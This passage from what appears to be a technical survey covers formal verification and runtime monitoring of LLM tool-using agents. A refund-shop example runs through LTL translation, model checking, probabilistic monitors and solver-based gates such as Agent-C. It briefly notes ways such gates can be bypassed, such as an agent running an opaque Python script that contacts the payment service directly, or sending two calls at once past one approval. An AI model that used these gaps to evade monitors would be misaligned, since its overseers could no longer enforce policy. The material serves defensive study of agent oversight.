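| LTL: students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| LTL: researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| LTL: students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| LTLf: students on a specialist course, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| LTLf: students on a specialist course, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| LTLf: mostly attendees of a research symposium, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
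| LTL: novices, after reading a textbook | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| LTL: novices, after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

I expect lower error rates on ordinary business rules, because the researchers picked questions that people had gotten wrong before. The groups also answered different sets of questions, so small gaps between rows mean little. Training seems to help a lot. The 2023 specialist students got 92% of the answers right on the original LTL test, though that test also includes easier questions about traces.

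The most common mistake in writing LTL was to leave out an "always". In R3, this mistake gives `refund → F confirm` instead of `G(refund → F confirm)`. Without the `G`, the formula checks for a refund only at the first step of the session. The first step of T is `verify`, so the shortened formula is true of T even though the agent never confirms the refund. The formula looks correct, and a monitor using it would report no violation.

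Speed was less of a problem than accuracy. The 57 students took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, or about five minutes per question, including idle time. The questions already named the propositions, so this figure roughly indicates how long it takes to write a formula, but excludes time spent talking with the policy owner. None of these studies measured how many hours the whole job takes. A team could measure its own effort by recording, for each rule, the hours spent, the number of questions it asked the policy owner, and the number of times it had to change the formula because of a test.

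One safeguard is to have a second person read and approve the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They showed 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic (a relative of LTL with time intervals and numerical conditions) for a team playing a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

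The errors were dangerous because people tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Showing the specification as indented English or a decision tree was not significantly different from showing the raw formula. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, 2024), reports 65% accuracy, which neither active learning nor feedback improved significantly. These specifications were 17 to 49 symbols long and required reasoning about positions on a board, so R2 should be easier. Still, approval from someone who has only read the formula is weak evidence that it is right.

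People find concrete traces easier to judge. In the LTLf study, deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula was the easiest kind of question for every group. The specialist students got 2–3% of these questions wrong, and the symposium group got 8% wrong. The manager who judges a session of one approval and two refunds has an even easier task, because it involves no formula.

### Translation by language models

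A language model can write the formula instead, and its output can be scored in two ways. A formula is well-formed if a parser accepts it, and correct if it is equivalent to the intended formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. An algorithm can decide equivalence for LTL.

The two scores can differ widely. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) added grammar constraints and retrieved examples to Mistral-7B, a small open model. Well-formed output rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but correct output rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas were well formed and 27.8% were correct. Grammar constraints ensure, almost by definition, that a formula parses, but they don't ensure that it has the intended meaning.

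Low scores of this kind partly reflect small or old models. In 2024, Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write past-time LTL and reached 30% on 30 difficult sentences. The figures that Dantas and colleagues cite for the bottleneck, 24.8–34.2% correct, concern planning problems in a different language. Schön and colleagues tested current models in November 2026, with one run each, and scored them by equivalence:

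| Translator | Robot instructions (678) | Nested formulas (1,992) | Mine rover commands (599) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' small classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The classifier chooses among fixed options, such as whether the instruction forbids a place and which place, and a fixed program assembles its choices into a formula. The formulas are therefore always well formed, but a fifth of those for the robot instructions were wrong.

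The rover test is probably the closest match for the shop. The rover has a fixed list of 36 propositions and eleven families of patterns, much as an agent has a fixed list of tools and a policy of fairly ordinary rules. The nested formulas combine eleven operators in ways that few policies would. High accuracy per rule still leaves doubt about a whole policy. If errors were independent, a 20-rule policy would be entirely correct 57% of the time with 97.2% accuracy per rule, and 15% of the time with 91.0%.

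These tests also assume that each sentence has one intended formula. A model could return A every time for "Refunds need a supervisor's approval", even though the shop meant B.

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 real requirements from software documents, had six models translate each into a formula five times, and graded the 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time on a single attempt, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, was right 63% of the time. The faults they recorded included 32 cases of missing logic, 29 badly formulated propositions, 23 formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated, and only two syntax errors.

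The requirement with the worst results, at 17%, allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A similar rule for the shop would be "Refunds are allowed except on sale items". The typical wrong answer has the form `G(¬sale_item → refund_allowed)`. When the item is on sale, the left-hand side is false, so the implication is true and the formula doesn't rule out a refund. The correct formula is `G(refund → ¬sale_item)`.

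Choosing propositions is a separate skill, and some benchmarks make it look easier than it is. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) presents three datasets for scoring each stage of translation separately. It found that earlier translators relied on input in which phrases such as "the charging station" had already been replaced by accurate placeholders. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest supplying the propositions in advance, which is easier for tool-calling agents than for most systems because the list of tools already provides much of the vocabulary.

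Other translators involve the user. nl2spec, which Cosler and colleagues published in 2023, shows which fragment of the sentence became which part of the formula, so the user can correct one fragment without rewriting the rest. ConformalNL2LTL, from the group that collected the robot instructions, prompts the user for help when more than one candidate remains plausible, using a threshold calibrated to a chosen success rate. Both can expose an ambiguity, but only if the model is uncertain about it.

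There is less evidence on agent policies. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the τ-bench retail policy in their own specification language. Under both these rules and hand-written ones, an agent reached 100% conformance and completed 42.11% of tasks within the policy. The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to include extra checks. The result is encouraging, but it covers one policy and one agent model, and two different sets of rules can easily give the same score if the agent never reaches the situations where they differ.

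### Testing the finished formulas

Example traces are the most useful test of a formula, especially pairs that differ in one respect. For each rule, the specification writer starts with a compliant trace and makes variants by deleting the required call, moving it one step too late, or attaching it to a different order. The policy owner labels the results, and the formula has to agree with the labels.

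Anand and colleagues automate this procedure. One language model translates the manual while another writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not. A deterministic program compares the labels with the formulas' verdicts and sends disagreements back. The translator may contest a label by citing the manual, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues treat agreement as evidence, not proof. All three models read the same manual, so they may well share a misreading. For example, if they all take an approval to cover the whole session, every label will agree with A. A few labels from the policy owner would guard against that.

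Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that someone can compare it with the policy. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed rules that render `G p` as "always p holds". The resulting English is clumsy but faithful to the formula. A language model would write more readable English, but it might hide an error in the formula by describing what the author probably meant. The English format helped little in the capture-the-flag experiment, so back-translation is better used alongside traces than in place of them.

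A solver can check, without human help, that some trace satisfies the formula and that some trace violates it. These checks catch contradictions, such as a formula that both requires and forbids a refund, but they catch few errors of meaning. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* tests, 86.2% of outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, while 27.8% were correct. So at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed all three checks were wrong.

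Vacuity is a subtler fault. R3 correctly holds in every session without a refund. But if a developer renames the tool `issue_refund` and nobody updates the labelling function, the proposition `refund` is never true, and the monitor misses every breach of R2 and R3 without any sign of trouble. A simple precaution is to count how often each rule's trigger occurs in real logs and investigate any rule whose count is zero.

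Here R2 and R3 would both show up, since each depends on `refund`. The solver's checks need similar care. Several students in the LTL study wrote `G red U ¬red`, which no trace that begins with red can satisfy. A trace that begins without red satisfies it immediately, so a plain satisfiability check accepts the formula. The solver should therefore look for a satisfying trace in which the rule applies, here one that begins with red.

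Rules that work separately can also conflict. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent sends no confirmation once the customer has opted out of messages, `G(opt_out → G ¬confirm)`. A session without refunds satisfies both this rule and R3, so a satisfiability check doesn't detect the conflict. But if the customer opts out straight after a refund, R3 requires a confirmation and the new rule forbids it. An algorithm can find such cases by searching for a partial trace that can still be continued to satisfy each rule separately, but not both together.

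Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, test whether every trace that satisfies a new formula also satisfies a set of existing safety rules. If not, they give the language model a counterexample to work from. None of their final formulas violated the rules. However, a formula that no trace satisfies would pass this test automatically, and the existing rules may be wrong. The safety rule in their running example contains `right_turn → straight_500m → left_turn`, apparently meant as a sequence of manoeuvres, but there is no temporal operator between the three propositions, so they all refer to the same moment.

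### What a learned checker costs

Using a judge also requires interpreting the policy. If the judge's rubric, its written instructions, only repeats "Refunds need a supervisor's approval", the judge has to choose between A and B itself, and its choice may vary from one trace to the next. The shop has to put the same questions to the policy owner whether it writes a specification or a rubric, so that work doesn't affect the comparison between them.

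Labelling traces adds further work. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of violations, the shop needs 59 violating traces, and the judge has to catch every one. If one session in fifty contains a violation, finding 59 real ones means labelling about 3,000 sessions. Editing compliant traces to add violations takes far less work, though the edited traces may be easier to judge than real violations. The shop also needs compliant traces to measure false alarms, and it should exclude the traces it used to tune the rubric from the final measurement.

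Some of this work has to be repeated when a model or the policy changes. If the provider replaces the judge's model, the shop can rerun the old traces and keep their labels. If the agent's model changes, the shop needs fresh traces because the agent may make new kinds of mistake. A policy change can invalidate the labels. Neither model change requires a new formula for R2, as long as the tools and the log format stay the same.

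Inference also adds to the cost. A judge that reviews each session at the end reads the trace once, while one that must approve every tool call in advance rereads the growing trace each time. With 20 calls of 500 tokens each, the second judge reads 105,000 tokens instead of 10,000, although caching can make the repeated part cheaper.

Formal checking also adds time at run time. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without a guard, 480 with their solver-based system, and 494 with DynaGuard, a language model trained to check policies. On the shorter adversarial tasks, the solver-based system was slightly slower than DynaGuard. The difference in memory was clearer, with the solver-based system using 69.7 GB on ordinary tasks and DynaGuard using 81.4 GB. A simple monitor for R2 would need far less than either, since it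 only has to store whether an approval has occurred.

### A break-even calculation

Let N be the number of sessions in a year, k the number of policy changes and m the number of model changes that require revalidation. The formal checker costs F₀ to set up, F₁ per policy change and f per session. The learned checker costs L₀, L₁ and l for the same things, plus M for each revalidation. If l is greater than f, the formal checker is cheaper once N exceeds

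N* = [(F₀ − L₀) + k(F₁ − L₁) − mM] / (l − f)

The following numbers are invented and matter only for how they affect the result. Setup costs $12,000 for the formal checker and $5,000 for the learned one. Each policy change costs $1,500 and $1,000 respectively, and each session costs $0.001 and $0.021. Four revalidations a year cost $500 each.

| Invented case | Break-even, sessions in the first year |
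| --- | --- |
| No policy changes | 250,000 |
| 6 policy changes | 400,000 |
| 24 policy changes | 850,000 |
| 24 policy changes, with language-model drafts cutting F₁ to $700 | formal checker cheaper from the start |
| 6 policy changes, with a judge already running for R4, so that l is $0.002 | 8,000,000 |

Frequent policy changes are a reason to avoid formulas only if updating a formula and its tests takes more work than updating a rubric and its labels. Good machine translation of policies into formulas could make the formula easier to update than the rubric, so the accuracy of current models matters a great deal here.

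The case with R4 is probably the most realistic. The shop needs a judge for courtesy anyway, so adding R1 to R3 to the judge's prompt costs little. On these numbers, few shops would write formulas just to save money.

The break-even point also depends on the cost of errors. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a violation, the judge misses a tenth of those, and each miss costs the shop $50. Misses then add $0.05 per session to the cost of the learned checker, and the break-even point in the R4 case falls from 8 million sessions to about 157,000. This assumes the formulas are right. If the shop wrote A when it meant B, its monitor would miss every session in which the agent reuses an approval.

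## Model checking an agent before it is deployed

Once the shop has a formula for R2, it can test the rule against every run that the refund workflow allows, before the agent serves any customers. The usual algorithm searches for a run that breaks the rule, and if a complete search finds none, the rule holds.

### The search, step by step

1. Describe the workflow as states and transitions. Three yes-or-no variables, `verified`, `approved` and `refunded`, give 2³ = 8 possible states, and a session starts with all three false. The actions `verify`, `approve` and `refund` each make one variable true. The workflow allows `approve` only after verification, and `refund` only if `verified` and `approved` are both true. The test for `approved` is the guard. A session can end in any state.
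2. Negate the rule. In terms of these variables, R2 is `¬refunded W approved`. Its negation is `¬approved U (refunded ∧ ¬approved)`, which is true of a run if a refund happens while there is still no approval.
3. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the negation. It starts in the state `watching`. If `approved` becomes true first, it moves to `cleared`, and if `refunded` becomes true first, it moves to `violated`. It never leaves either of those, and only `violated` is an accepting state.
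4. Combine the workflow and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product is a pair, one workflow state and one automaton state, and each action updates both.
5. Search the product from the start for a run that ends in an accepting pair. The actions along such a run are the counterexample.

The table lists every pair that the search can reach.

| verified, approved, refunded | Automaton | Shortest path | With the guard | Without the guard |
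| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no, no, no | `watching` | start | reached | reached |
| yes, no, no | `watching` | `verify` | reached | reached |
| yes, yes, no | `cleared` | `verify`, `approve` | reached | reached |
| yes, yes, yes | `cleared` | `verify`, `approve`, `refund` | reached | reached |
| yes, no, yes | `violated` | `verify`, `refund` | not reached | reached |
| yes, yes, yes | `violated` | `verify`, `refund`, `approve` | not reached | reached |

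With the guard, the search finishes after four pairs without reaching `violated`, so R2 holds. If a developer deletes the guard, the search reaches two more pairs and reports the counterexample `verify`, `refund`. Trace T has the same fault, with a `read_order` between `verify` and `refund`.

All three variables are true in both the fourth and last rows, but only one of those runs obeys R2. The automaton's state records whether the approval or the refund came first.

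For a system that never halts, a bad run is infinite. The model checker then searches for an accepting pair on a cycle, and the counterexample is a path to the cycle followed by the cycle.

### Why the model's size is the main limit

The search time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model. In the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the formula, because the automaton for a formula with n operators can need roughly 2ⁿ states. The automata for R1 to R3 need only two or three states, so for rules like these the search time depends mostly on the size of the model.

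Every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. An agent that handles 11 orders at once, with three such variables per order, has 33 variables and about 8.6 billion possible states. Listing them at five bytes per state would take 43 GB. The guards limit each order to four of its eight states, which leaves about 4.2 million combinations, but each further order still multiplies that number by four.

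If the orders don't affect each other, the shop can check one order alone, and the result covers all of them. This doesn't work for R7, because the $500 limit applies to all the refunds in a session together. The shop can also use bounded model checking, which uses a solver to search for a run of up to k steps that breaks the rule. This is often much faster, but finding no such run rules out longer violations only if k steps are enough to reach every state. In the refund workflow, three steps are enough.

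### The language model as a free choice

Nobody can list the states of a large language model in this way, so people usually treat the model as a component that may choose any action the surrounding program allows. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. After verification, for instance, the agent may obtain an approval, keep talking or end the session, and the search follows each choice.

A proof of R2 therefore doesn't depend on which language model the shop uses. It also holds when a customer manipulates the agent with a cleverly worded message, as long as the real program enforces the guard.

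But if the shop only gives the agent a list of tools and describes the correct order in the prompt, the formal model has no guard to enforce that order. The model checker will immediately return `refund` as a counterexample, whichever language model the shop uses. So model checking mainly tests the program around the language model, and it is of little use when that program imposes no order.

Response rules are harder to prove. R3 fails even in the guarded workflow, because the agent may end the session straight after a refund. The shop could have the program send the confirmation itself. If the shop instead assumed that the agent always confirms eventually, the proof would be circular.

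The model also needs to allow more than one possible result for a tool call. In the example, `approve` always succeeds, but a real supervisor can refuse. A model that allowed both answers to every request would expose a guard that mistakes a refused request for an approval. The three-variable model cannot represent this bug.

Some counterexamples are spurious because the real program could never produce them. Suppose one branch issues refunds without approval, but only for test orders, which the live shop does not have. If the model leaves out the type of order, the search treats the branch as reachable and raises a false alarm. Adding the type removes the alarm but increases the number of states. If the program permits a run that the language model has never chosen, the counterexample still shows a real gap in the guard, because a new model version or an unusual customer might trigger that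 run.

A proof also leaves out anything the variables do not record, such as whether the refund went to the right account. And it does not show whether the formula means what the shop intended.

### Checking workflow graphs

Some agent frameworks already ask developers to write the workflow as a graph, which saves them from building a model by hand. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph from four such frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. The tool looks for structural defects, such as a step with no way forward, and checks temporal rules with the product search described above.

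Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five (27.8%) had structural defects. In one, a developer had added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails without connecting it to the step that sends them. Ten workflows (55.6%) failed a policy requiring a human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included known bad patterns, so these rates don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The approval figure is also less certain, because the precision they report for this check implies three clear violations, one false alarm and six arguable cases.

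By default, the approval check passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere, even on a branch unrelated to refunds. For R2, the shop needs the optional version, which deletes all the human steps and tests whether the refund step is still reachable from the start. The result also depends on recognising human steps, which the tool does for LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name. A human step called `supervisor_approval` would cause a false alarm, while an automatic step called `humanize_reply` could hide a missing approval.

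In a small test of temporal checks, Xavier and colleagues compared an exhaustive product search with ten random traces per workflow. The search found one violation that the traces had missed, a draft email with no human review after it. The structural checks were fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 steps. The search treats every branch as possible, so it misses no violation if the extracted graph is right, but Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

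Their rule language, however, cannot express R2 directly, and its version of R3 reports a violation only if a second refund comes before the first confirmation. One of their 15 test policies is supposed to require approval for software deployments, but its formula requires the approval to come after the deployment.

Another small test, a 2026 preprint with 15 agent scenarios, presents its method as model checking, but its best-performing component checks recorded traces and so does not cover runs that never happened. That component scored 86.67%, against 80% for simple conditions on individual actions, a difference of one scenario. Each method's score was the same in all three repetitions, so the repetitions do little to show how well the result would carry over to other scenarios. Dantas and colleagues rate the preprint at high risk of bias.

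### Checking plans

An agent without a fixed workflow can write a plan before it acts, which gives the checker something finite to examine. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used language models to translate plans from a planning benchmark into input for the model checker NuSMV. The language models also wrote a formula for the goal, usually of the form `F goal`. For comparison, the same language models judged directly whether each plan was valid.

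| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy where there was a verdict | Accuracy if no verdict counts as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.59% |

The formal approach was less accurate for both language models, and with GPT-5 it took about three times as long. NuSMV searches correctly, so the errors probably come from the translation. Ramani and colleagues also found cases where a system model passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Newer language models probably translate better, but as long as a language model writes both the system model and the formula, the proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate.

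*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a system for everyday planning, lets users correct the translation of their rules into formulas. GPT-4 writes the formulas and translates them back into English for the user's approval. It also translates the plan for the model checker, but users don't review that translation. Users set how strictly each rule applies with sliders. Rules with a low setting may be left out of a given check, so a plan that passes has not always been checked against every rule.

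Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people. Each worked on two tasks, such as scheduling a week, under four conditions: with the full system, without the sliders, without the rule review, and with the language model alone. Participants rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. They also rated it significantly higher on the same three measures than the version without rule review, which still had the model checker, so being able to correct the rules seems to have mattered a lot. The study did not measure whether the plans were correct.

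In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan in a small formal language, so the plan does not have to be translated. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks that every path through the plan meets the tools' requirements, cannot get stuck and obeys the policy. In the paper's example, the plan looks up an airline reservation and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The plan omits another check the policy requires, that no flight on the reservation has already flown, so Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tool. Dafny reasons about the condition `hours ≤ 24` directly instead of using a separate state for each number of hours, which avoids one cause of state explosion.

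The agent can still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never pass all the checks. He and colleagues therefore add a monitor that blocks any call that would break the specification. In tests on 207 tasks with four language models, the system had no violations, while the comparison systems reached at most 93% conformance. The monitor enforces the same specification that defines conformance, whether or not the plan passed, so this result alone is not evidence that plan verification helps. Task success was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The plan may well have contributed more to this gain than to conformance, since it shows the agent another route when the monitor blocks a call.

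### Probabilities learned from traces

Free choice covers every action the program allows, however unlikely. For a rule such as R8, which limits how often something happens, the checker needs probabilities. A Markov chain gives each transition a probability that depends only on the current state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at each step after verification an unguarded agent keeps talking with probability 50%, obtains an approval with 40%, ends the session with 9% and issues an unapproved refund with 1%. Let p be the probability that it issues a refund before obtaining any approval. Talking leads back to the same state, so p = 0.01 + 0.5p, which gives p = 2%. A probabilistic model checker solves such equations for all the states at once.

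*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns the chain from recorded traces. An expert chooses the yes-or-no facts that define the states, and the program counts how often one state follows another. It then adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that an event missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. For rare events, this correction can affect the estimate more than the data do. For example, if 100 observed steps after verification include no unapproved refund, and four kinds of step are possible, the estimated probability of an unapproved refund is 1/104, or just under 1%.

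The statistical bounds cover errors from having too few traces. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that their driving examples need between 185 and 1,016 traces for a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Their household robot tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger guarantee. They used 30 traces per scenario or task and say that this doesn't certify the chains. Even with enough traces, a margin of ten percentage points would be too wide for the 1% limit in R8.

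The bounds do not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states. Suppose the refund agent gives in when a customer asks for the third time. If the states don't record the number of requests, the chain averages over customers who keep asking and those who don't, and gives the wrong probability for both, however many traces the shop collects. The chain also describes only the agent and customers that produced the traces, so its estimates can be far too optimistic when the agent faces an attacker.

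Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use the chain during operation, intervening when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Without the system, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With a threshold of 90%, stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour to 2.60% and completion to 10.42%, while warning it cut them to 14.07% and 47.74% respectively. In driving tests, which involved no language model, a threshold of 70% gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. A threshold of 30% raised no false alarms and gave 12.57 seconds' warning in the same collision scenario.

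### Proofs about permissions

Some tools prove properties of an agent's permissions without modelling its behaviour. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox system for agents, checks outgoing requests against a policy and includes a prover that verifies what the policy permits. According to the documentation page *Policy Prover*, the prover translates the policy into constraints and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any combination of values would allow something dangerous. This can reveal easily overlooked interactions between settings, such as a read-only file system with a writable folder mounted over part of it.

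A permission proof is enough for an outright ban. If the policy blocks every request to delete an order, and all requests pass through the sandbox, the agent can't delete an order in any session. R2 is different because the policy has to allow refunds at some times and block them at others. Proving that the agent may call the refund service does not show that an approval came first.

The policy can include the approval as a condition, for example `tool != "refund" || approved`. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a Z3-based framework for proving properties of expressions in its Common Expression Language. Such a proof could show that the condition never allows a refund while `approved` is false, whatever the amount or account. It would not show that `approved` becomes true only after a supervisor agrees. That depends on the program that sets the variable, so the shop would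 still need to model-check the workflow.

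## Monitoring and blocking tool calls with a formal rule

If the refund agent may call any tool in any order, the shop has no workflow to verify in advance, but a runtime monitor can still check each session as it happens. A monitor placed between the agent and the tools, called a gate, receives each call before the tool runs and can block it.

### An automaton for each rule

A finite automaton stores only its current state instead of the whole trace. The automaton from the model-checking search can also monitor R2, where `watching` corresponds to the verdict "open" and `cleared` to "satisfied". On T, it stays in `watching` for two steps and moves to `violated` at the refund in step 3. The same automaton monitors R1 with different event names.

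The automaton for R3 moves to `pending` after a refund and back to `clear` after a confirmation. The verdict in both states is "open" until the `end` event, when it becomes "satisfied" in `clear` and "violated" in `pending`. A rule about individual orders, such as R5, needs one copy of the automaton for each order.

Bauer and colleagues generate such automata automatically from LTL formulas. Their monitors have the smallest possible number of states and report every violation as soon as it is certain. In the worst case, monitor size grows doubly exponentially with formula length, but monitors for ordinary rules are much smaller. For a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

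Their construction assumes that a trace can continue forever, which makes it useless for R3. Every state has the verdict "open", so minimisation merges them all into one. The automaton above avoids this only because it has an `end` event.

### Rewriting the rule after each step

Formula progression stores a formula instead of a state. After each event, a program rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the session still has to satisfy. Atomic propositions become true or false, and the temporal operators follow these patterns, where φ′ stands for the rewritten form of φ:

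| Formula | After one step |
| --- | --- |
| `G φ` | φ′ ∧ `G φ` |
| `F φ` | φ′ ∨ `F φ` |
| `φ W ψ` | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ `φ W ψ`) |

At step 3 of T, the event is `refund`, so `approve` and `¬refund` are both false. R2 becomes false ∨ (false ∧ R2), which simplifies to false. R3 becomes (true → `F confirm`) ∧ R3, which simplifies to `F confirm` ∧ R3. The whole trace gives the following formulas.

| Step | Event | What remains of R1 | What remains of R2 | What remains of R3 |
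| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | | `¬read_order W verify` | `¬refund W approve` | `G(refund → F confirm)` |
| 1 | `verify` | true | `¬refund W approve` | `G(refund → F confirm)` |
| 2 | `read_order` | true | `¬refund W approve` | `G(refund → F confirm)` |
| 3 | `refund` | true | false | `F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)` |
| 4 | `approve` | true | false | `F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)` |
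| 5 | `end` | true | false | false, as no steps are left |

A rule is satisfied when its remaining formula is true, violated when the formula is false, and open otherwise. When the session ends, any remaining `G` or `W` formula counts as true and any remaining `F` formula counts as false.

The program can also use the remaining formula to give the agent feedback. After step 3, `F confirm` means that the agent still has to send the customer a confirmation. A second refund would add another `F confirm`, so the program has to remove duplicates to keep the formula from growing with the session. With duplicates removed, R2 can only stay unchanged, become true or become false, and these outcomes correspond to the three states of its automaton.

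Simple rewriting can detect a violation late. In the earlier conflict between R3 and the opt-out rule, the formulas that remain after the opt-out include `F confirm` and `G ¬confirm`. Nothing can satisfy both, but rewriting does not reduce them to false, so the verdict stays open until the session ends. An automaton built from both rules together reports the violation at the opt-out. A progression monitor can do the same if it also uses a solver to check whether the remaining formulas can all be satisfied together.

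### What a gate can enforce by halting

R3 stays open through step 4 of T because a confirmation could still follow. Refusing calls does not help much with a rule like this. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor limited to watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety properties. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as background for its own monitor.

The monitor's decision depends only on the steps so far, so if it halts one run at some step, it also halts every other run that begins with the same steps. It therefore accepts the runs that have no forbidden beginning, and a rule that can be defined this way is called a safety property. Halting works well for R2 because the monitor can stop the session just before the unapproved refund. It backfires for R3 because there is nothing to stop before the refund, and halting after the refund leaves the customer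 without the confirmation that R3 requires.

A gate also cannot enforce some safety rules, because it can prevent only violations that consist of a call it controls. For example, an agent breaks the safety rule "Check the inbox at least every ten minutes" by doing nothing, so there is no call to refuse.

For R3, the shop can use the same workaround as with FORGE's policies and refuse `end` while a refund is unconfirmed. If the customer leaves, the shop's program could send the confirmation itself, but it would then be doing more than halting.

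### Conditions of the guarantee

If a gate blocks every tool call that would violate a safety rule, no session can break the rule. This guarantee holds for any language model, as does a proof about a guarded workflow, but it depends on three conditions.

Every relevant call has to pass through the gate before it takes effect. Li and colleagues assume a complete record of tool calls and note that this record excludes computation inside an opaque script. If the refund agent can run a Python script that contacts the payment service directly, a gate on `refund` receives only a request to run Python. The gate also has to check and record calls one at a time. Suppose the shop requires one approval per refund, and the agent sends two refunds at once after a single approval. If the gate checks both against the same history, it allows both.

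The propositions also have to be correct. If the approval tool wrongly reports an approval, the gate will let the refund through. When a trained model supplies propositions, its errors can also lead the gate to make wrong decisions.

The formula must also match the policy the shop intended, because a gate enforces a formula just as reliably when it misstates the policy.

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only compliance with the rules. A gate that refuses every call satisfies R1 and R2, but it also blocks every refund.

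### Agent-C's rule language

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, checks each tool call with a logic solver while the language model is still generating it. Its rules consist of predicates over calls and their arguments. R5, which requires an approval for the same order, looks like this:

`Before(refund(order=o1), True, approve(order=o2), o1 == o2)`

Every refund needs an earlier approval with a matching order number. The second entry limits which refunds the rule covers, so replacing `True` with a condition on the amount could exempt small refunds. `After` has the same form but requires a later call, which covers R3. `Forall` restricts the arguments of every call to a tool, `Exists` requires at least one call, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order.

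Rules can also use the output of earlier calls and look up facts in the shop's database through read-only functions. For example, one τ-bench rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card, but the trace may not show how the customer paid. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this data during the session.

Agent-C's predicates relate pairs of calls, so none of them describes what happens between two calls. They can't express, from order alone, the rule that each refund needs a new approval. If `a` is an approval and `r` is a refund, the sequence `a r a r a r` obeys that rule and `a r a a r r` breaks it, but any combination of the predicates on these two tools either allows both sequences or rejects both. The shop could get around this by numbering the approvals, requiring every refund to cite an approval number, and forbidding two refunds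 from citing the same one.

### The solver query and resampling

For each proposed call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It parses the tool name and arguments and checks the arguments' types.
2. It runs the database lookups that the rules need.
3. It appends the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one formula in first-order logic.
4. It uses the solver Z3 to test whether some continuation of the trace, up to the end of the session, would satisfy the rules.
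5. If there is one, the tool runs and its output joins the trace. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the language model tries again.

At step 3 of T, the earlier positions already hold `verify` and `read_order`, so no approval can come before the refund. The formula therefore has no solution, and Agent-C discards the refund. R3 alone would not block it, because the solver can still place a confirmation at a later position. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker and repeats the test. If a refund is still unconfirmed, the test fails and the session ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session with a normal end marker satisfies the rules, but the theorem does not cover sessions that end with the error status.

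Z3 may also time out after two minutes. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so a timeout can cause an unnecessary refusal but not a violation.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can control generation token by token. When a call fails the test, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the tool name and generates again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. Providers of closed models do not expose the token probabilities this needs, so Agent-C sends the whole prompt again instead. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message with the possible reasons.

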